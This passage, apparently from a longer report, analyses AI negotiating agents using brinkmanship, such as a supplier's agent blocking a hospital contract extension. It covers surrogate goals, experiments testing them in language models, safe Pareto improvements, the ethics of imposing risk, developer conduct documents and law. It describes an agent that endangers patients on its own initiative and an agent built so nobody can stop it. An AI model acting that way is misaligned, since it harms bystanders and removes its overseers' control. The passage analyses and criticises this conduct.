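The agent can also set the fixed precondition that Hwang's model suggested, and refuse to discuss the price until both firms have signed the extension. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni considers a more general version, in which an agent closes the channel through which it would learn of the other side's commitments. The other side then has less reason to commit to a high demand, because the demand can't influence an agent that won't see it. DiGiovanni warns that both agents may do this at once. An agent that stops listening to price offers should at least keep listening to messages about deliveries.

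Another policy is to refuse any demand made under threat, but to discuss the same request once the danger has gone. Like Hwang's thresholds, this discourages threats only if enough targets do it. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a firm commitment never to give in may provoke punishment from threateners who want to discourage such commitments.

Firm commitments can also conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, before either can see that the other has done the same. Letting them back down in that case may not help, because an agent known to back down invites high demands. A policy of refusing demands backed by coercion seems safer in this respect, because it fixes how an agent responds to pressure but leaves its share open to negotiation. Two agents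 that both follow this policy can still reach a deal.

The contract can include safe default terms under which deliveries continue for ninety days after it expires unless both firms agree otherwise. Neither agent could then stop deliveries at the deadline by refusing an extension. But a firm that prefers the old terms may stall. If cotton prices have risen, the hospital group would benefit from paying last year's price for another ninety days. Backdating the new price to the day the old contract expired removes most of that advantage.

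In arbitration, the firms let an outsider set the price while deliveries continue. If arbitrators tend to split the difference, each side has a reason to open with an extreme position. Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for players' salaries, reduces this problem by making the arbitrator choose one of the two offers. The firms give up some control over the price and pay a fee. But by the earlier figures, a fee of up to £5,700 each would cost them no more than an evenly matched contest, and arbitration would spare patients the risk of interrupted deliveries.

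Finally, the agent can hand the talks to a human, who may have the authority to offer something it can't, such as a different delivery schedule. This is risky if the hospital group knows the human is softer than the agent, because the group then has a reason to raise the danger until the human appears. The human should get deliveries moving first and then resume the price talks from the agent's last offer.

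Most of these methods work best before anyone is in danger. The table shows what they can do if the hospital group's agent has already blocked the extension and stocks are low.

| | Effect once the danger exists |
|---|---|
| Better alternatives | Another buyer protects the supplier's income but does nothing for the wards |
| Fixed precondition | Asks for the one step that would remove the danger, but cannot force it |
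| Refusing coerced demands | Leaves the danger in place in the hope of fewer threats later |
| Safe default terms | Keep deliveries going if the contract already contains them; hard to agree on in the middle of a dispute |
| Arbitration | Helps if the arbitrator can order deliveries within hours and settle the price later |
| Handing over to a human | Can produce an emergency delivery, if somebody answers in time |

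If none of these works, the agent must choose between the patients' safety and its principal's money. The supplier can make that choice easier by letting the agent accept the worse price for only a month, long enough to refill the shelves, leaving the rest of the contract open. The hospital group then gains something from its threat, but much less than it wanted.

### Surrogate goals

Unlike the methods above, which try to make threats fail, a surrogate goal lets threats work as well as before but makes them harmless if carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the centre, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

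In Baumann's example, a woman called Alice wants above all to stay alive. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still hand over her money, but if she refuses, the result is a sphere instead of her death. People can't easily change their goals like this, but developers may be able to change an AI agent's.

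For the supplier, suppose the hospital group might threaten to spend £5,000 on adverts attacking it unless it cuts its price. A surrogate goal would work like this:

1. Before any dispute, the supplier gives its agent an added goal of preventing other firms from burning their own money as a threat. The agent must treat the burning of £5,000 as seriously as £5,000 of hostile adverts.
2. The supplier lets the hospital group verify this.
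3. The hospital group, which has no interest in the adverts except as a threat, threatens to burn £5,000 instead.
4. The agent gives in as often as it would have given in to the threat of adverts.
5. If the agent refuses and the hospital group carries out its threat, the group is £5,000 poorer, as it would have been anyway, and the supplier is unharmed.

The hospital group needs a reason to switch to the harmless threat, since both threats cost it the same and work equally well. DiGiovanni suggests making the agent very slightly more willing to give in to the harmless one. This may not be enough if the hospital group has an advantage the supplier doesn't know about, such as a friendly newspaper that might run the adverts at half price. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that a bigger inducement would cover such cases but would make the agent easier to extort.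 Even without a bigger inducement, surrogate goals do not reduce successful extortion.

The other difficulty Baumann raises is that people usually judge what an agent cares about from what it does. An agent with a good surrogate goal ignores people burning money in everyday life, because otherwise it would waste its principal's resources on stopping them. But then an observer has little reason to believe that the agent cares about money being burned. A supplier could publish its agent's instructions, but the hospital group would still have to trust that the supplier was using them.

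### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld and four colleagues reported the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. They wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand.

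Each scenario came in three versions: one with an ordinary threat, one with a surrogate threat, and one with a pointless threat that the model should ignore. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. An example of a pointless threat is to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

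Some models were inclined never to give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore added instructions about which threats deserve a concession, so the results don't show how the models would respond without those instructions.

They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
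- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, so that it learns to answer surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones.
- The three-step method gives the model three separate tasks. It detects whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version.
- The last method is the same as the three-step method, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

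The separation matters because the model that makes the final decision is shown only the ordinary threat. If it were shown that the other side would only burn its own money, it might refuse more often, since refusing would cause no real harm. The hospital group would then have no reason to make the harmless threat.

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The order was the same across the models tested. Fine-tuning also worked better when the model learned from its own earlier answers than when it learned from those of the more powerful GPT-4.

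The three-step method did better on side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to any threat, such as a bush fire. A good surrogate goal should not change the model's choices in these scenarios.

| | Approximate change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
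| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores considerably, mostly because the model more often refused to answer. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

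The study gives some reason to think developers could build such an agent, but less reason to think it would help. The models it names, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. Newer models would probably be better at the detecting and rewriting. A more lasting limitation is that the scripts contained no real opponent who had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, or whether to threaten it instead of the principal. Each scenario also allowed only two answers, giving in or refusing. The supplier's agent could instead make a counter-offer or call a lawyer, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

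### Why a shared disaster is harder to replace

Surrogate goals suit threats like the adverts, where one side decides to hurt the other. The hospital group can burn money instead of buying adverts because it chooses which to do. But a lorry breaking down when the shelves are empty is an accident, so nobody can choose to replace it with something harmless.

The hospital group could copy the risk, for example by drawing a number each day and burning 380 if the wrong one came up. But once the wrong number came up, the group would rather keep the money, so the threat would not be credible. To make it credible, the group would have to hand the money to a machine or a third party in advance. It would also have to stop endangering the wards.

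Replacing a shared disaster therefore usually takes both sides. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change in the agents' instructions a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played. Surrogate goals are a special case. In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative:

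| | Country B demands the desert | Country B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A demands the desert** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Country A gives way** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries agree to send their leaders to claim the desert without an army, but they tell their representatives to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war, worth −3. The representatives then face the same choices as before and should make the same demands. When both demand the desert, though, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. If each representative makes the demand a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, this happens one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

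Both countries have to change their instructions, because an army that meets an unarmed leader takes everything. The scheme also assumes that the representatives will play two games the same way if only the labels differ. That is doubtful for language models, because their choices in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios varied with the wording. The poor results of the simple prompt are another reason for doubt.

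DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether each side would want to take part. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each insists on its own principal's favourite slot, so the principals never meet, although both would have accepted a third slot. To fix this, each assistant keeps its original strategy but adds a renegotiation step. If those strategies would lead to a bad outcome for both, and both assistants propose the same improvement, they switch to it.

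They proved that, under certain assumptions, each side prefers to be willing to renegotiate, and that neither then does worse than in its least favourite efficient outcome. In the supply dispute, that would mean losing at most 20 instead of 380. But the assumptions are demanding. The agents must read each other's code exactly, and each must expect the other not to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange between firms.

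Agents may also demand more once failure harms them less, just as Powell's missile defences made the United States bolder. If the supplier knew that a clash would be harmless, it might ask for 40 instead of 20, and the hospital group would have been better off keeping the old arrangement. DiGiovanni points out that a counterpart will take part only if doing so doesn't lead to higher demands.

Safe default terms are perhaps the simplest version of the same idea. Both agents can demand whatever they would have demanded without them, but if they fail to agree, deliveries continue for ninety days while the firms find other partners. The firms then end up with the disagreement outcome instead of empty shelves, and neither has to read the other's code. More talks may fail because failure is less frightening, and the firms would then have to pay to switch partners. They should agree on the clause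 when they sign the contract, before either knows which of them will be short of time when the contract expires.

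## Whether creating risk can ever be justified

When a clause requires deliveries to continue for ninety days, a party gains little by blocking the extension. But many contracts have no such clause, and some opponents don't sign contracts at all. In those cases, an agent may have to choose between losing a dispute and creating a risk.

The strictest view is that an AI negotiating agent should never deliberately create risk. The best argument for a ban is that an agent allowed to create risk in exceptional circumstances has to decide whether its own are exceptional, while its reward may favour one answer and the other side can feed it false information. Anthropic gives similar reasons for firm rules in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company generally prefers good judgement to rules, but favours rules where mistakes are very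 serious, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Brinkmanship seems to meet all three conditions, although opponents can also exploit a known ban.

A more moderate view allows brinkmanship under strict conditions. Its best argument is that a ban applies the same rule to negotiations over the price of gauze and over the survival of a city. If creating a small risk to a few people were the only way to prevent a massacre, refusing to do so would be hard to justify to the victims.

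The most permissive view is that an agent may do whatever a human negotiator might do in its place. If a sales manager could have blocked the extension, it seems odd that the supplier should lose that option by sending software instead. A ban might also simply lead firms to bring managers back for the dangerous part of the talks. But human negotiators might lie or bully. The view is more plausible if it means that an agent may do whatever a human would be entitled to do, though it would still be necessary to work out what that is.

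### The case against

The argument for a ban has five premises:

1. The tactic endangers outsiders who have not agreed to it.
2. It uses their danger as a means of pressure.
3. The agent cannot know how large the risk is.
4. The harm may be irreversible.
5. The principal may have no right to authorise it.

Lack of consent cannot by itself make it wrong to create a risk, because ordinary life is full of risks that nobody agreed to. The lorry that brings the gauze might knock down a cyclist who never agreed to it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Always respecting this right would bring society to a halt, so he allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

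The risk to the cyclist is more or less justified because she gets deliveries too. Patients gain nothing when the supplier charges more, so the same reasoning doesn't justify the risk to them. Even if patients benefit in the long run from suppliers staying in business, that would justify a fair price but not a dangerous way of getting it.

Strikes are a harder comparison. Many people think rail workers may strike even though this strands passengers who had no vote in it. But most strikes inconvenience outsiders rather than endanger them. Striking nurses and doctors are usually expected to arrange emergency cover, which suggests that people see a difference between inconvenience and danger.

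The premise about using people's danger is weaker than it looks. A hospital group that counts its patients' losses as its own will pay to avoid a risk of just over 1 per cent, while one that counts only its own losses won't pay until the risk reaches 5.3 per cent. A supplier that threatens the first group with a 1.1 per cent risk is relying on the danger to patients. If it threatens the second group with a 6 per cent risk, the danger to patients is only a side effect, because the threat would work just as well if no patient were in danger. Many philosophers think it is worse to use a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. That principle alone would favour the supplier that creates the larger risk, which is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

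An agent with live stock figures may know the risk better than any manager would. But its errors do not cancel out, because it acts only when its estimate is low. Suppose blocking the extension carries a 1 per cent risk in half of all disputes and a 10 per cent risk in the other half, and the agent tells them apart correctly four times out of five. It has a limit of 1 per cent, so it blocks only when that is its estimate. One block in five will really carry a 10 per cent risk, and the average is

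0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8 per cent.

The agent is obeying its limit as well as it can and still runs nearly three times the permitted risk.

Hospitals can rebook most cancelled operations, but some patients can't wait, and the harm to them may be irreversible. Losing a dispute can also be irreversible if it bankrupts the supplier. The premise about irreversible harm is therefore strongest where somebody could die, and much weaker where the disaster would only cost money.

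The last premise is that a firm can risk its own £380,000 but not the patients' safety, and cannot give its agent a permission it doesn't have itself. Firms do authorise risks to strangers every day, for instance by running lorries, but within speed limits and safety rules that other people set. No such rules set how far a supplier may endanger a ward to get a better price. A government protecting its citizens has wider authority than a supplier. An agent that blocks the extension on its own initiative acts without anyone's authority.

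The objections show that each premise can fail somewhere. In a dispute about the price of hospital supplies, nearly all of them hold.

### Threats that it would be wrong to carry out

Much of the philosophical work on threats comes from the debate about nuclear deterrence. The usual objection to deterrence, as McMahan describes it in *Deterrence and Deontology*, was that it requires an intention to use nuclear weapons immorally, and that this intention is wrong even if the weapons are never used. According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions*, Anthony Kenny was among those who argued this way.

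Kavka (1978) argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people and might end the human race. But forming the intention would very likely prevent the attack, and then nobody would die.

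His argument assumes that people should do whatever has the best expected result when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, people would otherwise be likely to suffer serious injustice, and the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. A negotiation over the price of gauze falls far short of these conditions.

Kavka also thought that a rational and good person could not form such an intention, because he is "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". To make the threat believable, he would have to become a worse person or hand control to someone or something that would retaliate. Kavka mentions machines programmed to do so. A developer that trains an agent to be willing to endanger a ward is doing something similar, and would then have to worry about where else that willingness might appear.

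David Gauthier disagreed about what happens if the threat fails, arguing in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to act on it. In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh presents this as a challenge to the standard view that a rational person always does whatever has the best expected result. In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis sided with Kavka and stressed that most cases of deterrence raise no such paradox.

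Gauthier later changed his mind. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory counted both assurances and deterrent threats as rational, but his 1994 theory counted only assurances. Roughly, Gauthier's test in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) is whether carrying out a plan leaves people better off than if they had never made it. If the hospital group pays early because the supplier has promised a delivery, the supplier is still better off after delivering than if it had never promised. But if the supplier threatens to halt deliveries, the threat fails, and it then halts them, it loses £380,000 that it would have kept by staying silent. The test fits the agreements that interested Gauthier, in which, as Parfit (2001) describes them, each person gives the others a benefit larger than what they give up, so everyone gains if all keep their promises.

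Brinkmanship largely avoids the puzzle about intentions, because nobody has to decide later to cause the disaster. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking killing someone, as a driver does by speeding to get a sick passenger to hospital, from risking deliberately killing someone, as a mild-mannered youth does by joining a violent gang that may change him. The supplier's agent is in the driver's position, while Kavka's nation is in the youth's.

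The best excuse for a deterrent threat is that if it works, the nation never retaliates and the intention itself has harmed nobody. The supplier cannot use this excuse, because patients are in danger from the moment its agent blocks the extension, whether or not the hospital group gives way. In the earlier sums, the patients lost nothing when the group gave way, because the danger was assumed to begin only with a refusal. If the risk instead grows by half a percentage point a day and the group takes three days to sign, the patients have already run a 1.5 per cent risk, an average loss of 24, even though the threat succeeded.

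The objection to brinkmanship doesn't depend on whether intentions can be wrong in themselves. McMahan rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong because of the intention behind it, but he thinks there are other strong arguments against deterrence. Kavka's paper doesn't support a complete ban, however. Kavka saw risking a harm as importantly different from doing it, and he thought an absolute prohibition on imposing risk was unreasonable.

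### What could justify it

Four things can count in favour of creating a risk:

- It would stop an aggressor from doing something worse.
- No safer means would work.
- The risk is small, and the agent knows roughly how small.
- Everyone who bears the risk has agreed to it.

If everyone exposed to a risk has freely agreed to it, the other conditions for justifying it matter much less. For example, two racing drivers may risk a crash for a trophy even if neither is an aggressor. When the risk falls on outsiders who have not agreed, its justification depends entirely on those other conditions.

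An aggressor's wrongdoing can help justify creating risk, but only up to a point. In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell thinks that when someone's wrongful conduct forces another person either to harm him or to suffer harm, the victim may let the harm fall on the wrongdoer. He uses this principle to defend self-defence and some deterrent violence. The principle does not support letting harm fall on bystanders, and a shared disaster usually reaches them too.

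The table applies these tests to five cases.

| | Worse wrong to stop? | No safer means? | Small, known risk? | Do those at risk agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation or game | No | Not needed | No real danger | Yes |
| Price dispute | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Labour dispute | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Workers vote, outsiders do not |
| Resisting an extortionist | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Depends on what is at risk |
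| Preventing a mass-casualty attack | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |

Creating risk is easy to justify in a simulation or game. Researchers need agents to bluff and escalate in simulations to learn how they would act elsewhere. The one danger is that an agent may mistake a real negotiation for a simulation, so whoever runs the test should cut it off from real deliveries.

A price dispute does not justify deliberate risk. Taking the risk endangers patients and only moves money from one firm to the other, and the firms could use arbitration or temporary contracts instead.

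The hospital group may have a complaint separate from the patients'. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" covers both what usually happens and what morality requires. In one of his examples, a dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict refuses to do so unless the addict beats somebody up. That is a threat, but the same proposal from a stranger would be an offer. By this test, blocking an extension that the firms always sign is a threat. A new supplier that asks a high price during a shortage is making an offer, although the hospital group may feel it has just as little choice.

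In a labour dispute, creating risk is sometimes justified and sometimes not. Suppose an agent bargains for a nurses' union. Since 1974, American law has required unions to give hospitals ten days' written notice of a strike, which gives managers time to move patients and hire temporary staff. Notice and emergency cover remove most of the danger, and the strike becomes ordinary economic pressure. A sudden walkout from an intensive care unit would not be justified.

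If a strike threatens only a firm's survival, and the workers voted for it knowing that, those with the most to lose have had some say. But the ballot also binds the people who voted against it, and it authorises only the strike the members had in mind, not any further risk their agent later decides would be useful.

Whether an agent may create risk to **resist an extortionist** depends on who else could suffer. Suppose a criminal gang has locked the hospital group's computers and wants money. The group's agent could start wiping the system in stages, hoping the gang will settle before it loses everything it could sell. If the system holds only the group's old invoices, the group can take that risk. If it holds patients' records, Farrell's principle no longer supports taking the risk, and the group should turn to the police and its backups.

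**Preventing a mass-casualty attack** is the strongest case. Suppose an armed group has nerve agent in a city, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will use it and kill 10,000 people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths. If the police surround the building, the group will surrender four times out of five, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a scuffle breaks the containers and kills 20,000, including both the police and the group. The average falls to

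1% × 20,000 + 99% × 20% × 1,000 ≈ 400 deaths.

The residents haven't agreed to the risk, but most of the people in danger are also the people the police are protecting, so it comes much closer to passing Hansson's test. It passes if there is no safer option, such as an evacuation. But the risk isn't worth taking if the chance of a release is above about 4 per cent. A police force that put the chance at 1 per cent when it was actually 6 would cause more deaths on average than it prevented.

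### Whether the decision belongs to an agent

The usual reason for leaving a dangerous decision to a machine is speed, which rarely matters in brinkmanship. Brinkmanship works only if the other side, like Schelling's hitchhiker, has time to understand the danger and give way. For example, if an armed group has time to surrender, a police commander normally has time to decide whether to surround the building.

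Two programs in a dispute can threaten and concede within a second, too fast for a person to step in, but people can still decide beforehand what risks their program may run. If nobody foresaw the situation, an agent with only a second to decide whether to endanger strangers is poorly placed to judge that no safer means exists.

A person won't necessarily make a better decision than an agent. A commander may be angry, and people easily approve what a machine proposes, as the operators of the missile defence system in Iraq did. An agent can still help by estimating the risk and searching for safer options. It could also be allowed to lower a risk by itself but need a named person's approval to raise one.

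Requiring approval before a threat begins would reduce the agent's bargaining power less than letting a manager call the threat off once it is under way. It also means that somebody can answer for the decision.

### A million negotiations

A human negotiator who takes a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster will almost certainly never see one. If copies of one agent take that chance in a million negotiations, there will be ten disasters on average, and the probability of none at all is

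(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent.

The developer then can't say that the risk is too small to matter. It knows that people will get hurt, though not which people.

A million human negotiators taking the same chance would do as much harm as a million copies of an AI, and the total would be no more acceptable because many people caused it. But the AI's developer can prevent the harm by changing one rule, which no single person could do for a million human negotiators. The benefits multiply too, so if each use of the tactic does more good than harm on average, a million uses do as well. The number of copies is therefore not an independent argument against every use of the tactic. In price disputes, though, there is no overall benefit to multiply. The 6 per cent threat described earlier did £28,300 of damage on average, or £28.3 billion over a million disputes.

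Copies of an agent also share its mistakes. When human negotiators misjudge the danger, some guess too high and others too low, but an agent that underestimates it tenfold does so in every negotiation, and the ten disasters become a hundred. The disasters may also happen at the same time. If copies work for several suppliers in one city and the same flu epidemic misleads them all, the hospitals there can't borrow supplies from each other.

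One advantage of scale is that a developer could learn the true risk from so many negotiations. But it would do so by putting patients at risk, when it could study near misses and run simulations first.

### What developers tell their models

Developers now publish documents about how their models should behave, and parts of them apply to brinkmanship without being about it. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rules that no customer can override mostly forbid behaviour that might help bring about a catastrophe, break the law, "cause direct physical harm to people" or weaken the order of authority among instructions. An agent that blocks a contract extension may do none of these. Any harm to patients would be indirect and unlikely, and an empty ward is not a catastrophe on the scale the rule suggests.

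Anthropic addresses negotiation more directly, asking Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party while leaving that party to look after its own interests. It also asks Claude to weigh how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented and whether it is reversible. These are largely the right questions for the supply dispute, but Anthropic leaves the answer to Claude's judgement. Its absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, cover acts such as helping to attack power grids or make weapons capable of mass casualties. Its protection against manipulation through threats is for Claude's users, so it does not cover the hospital group, which is not a user of the supplier's agent.

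Anthropic asks for special caution before irreversible, destructive steps and says the best time to check with a person is just before one. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of an assistant that is asked to tidy a user's desktop and deletes everything on it. An agent told to get the best price would make the same kind of mistake if it emptied a ward to do so. But brinkmanship can consist of many reversible steps, such as a slow reply or a late delivery, so an agent that pauses only before an obviously destructive step might never pause.

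Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) puts human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 and meant it for models developed from 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The company opened the draft to public consultation.

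That would help in the supply dispute if the rules included a risk limit, because the agent would have to accept losing the argument about price rather than look for a loophole. It would also rule out an agent that nobody can stop, which a supplier might want for bargaining power. But human control doesn't determine what the humans may order. If the sales manager orders it to block the extension, an agent that merely obeys will do so.

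The developers could settle more of this question by saying whether a chance of harm counts as harm and, if so, how large the chance must be. They could also say whether withholding something the other side depends on counts as causing any harm that follows. Even a clear rule would not guarantee that an agent follows it, since Anthropic warns that Claude "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

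### How the law treats it

The law already covers some brinkmanship. A court can set aside a contract that one side signed under duress, which usually means an improper threat left that side no reasonable alternative. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral*, a 1971 New York case, a supplier of parts for navy radar sets stopped deliveries until its customer, which could not find another supplier in time, agreed to higher prices. The state's highest court found this was duress and let the customer recover the price increases.

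Courts are slower to intervene when a supplier refuses to extend an expiring contract than when it breaks an existing one, since refusing is usually within its rights. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that lawful pressure can amount to duress only in rare cases. It upheld a contract that a travel agency had signed for fear that Pakistan International Airlines would otherwise stop supplying it with tickets.

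Extortion is a crime, but definitions vary. The American Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, includes obtaining property by threatening to "inflict any other harm which would not benefit the actor". A disaster that would hurt both sides fits that wording fairly well, although a court would have to decide whether threatening only a chance of harm is enough.

Reckless endangerment is the closest match, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Under the same code, people commit it if they recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager who orders an agent to run down a ward's supplies could well be guilty. If the agent chose the tactic without being told to, a prosecutor would have to find a person who knew about the danger. A principal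 that never asked how its agent got good prices might therefore escape the charge.
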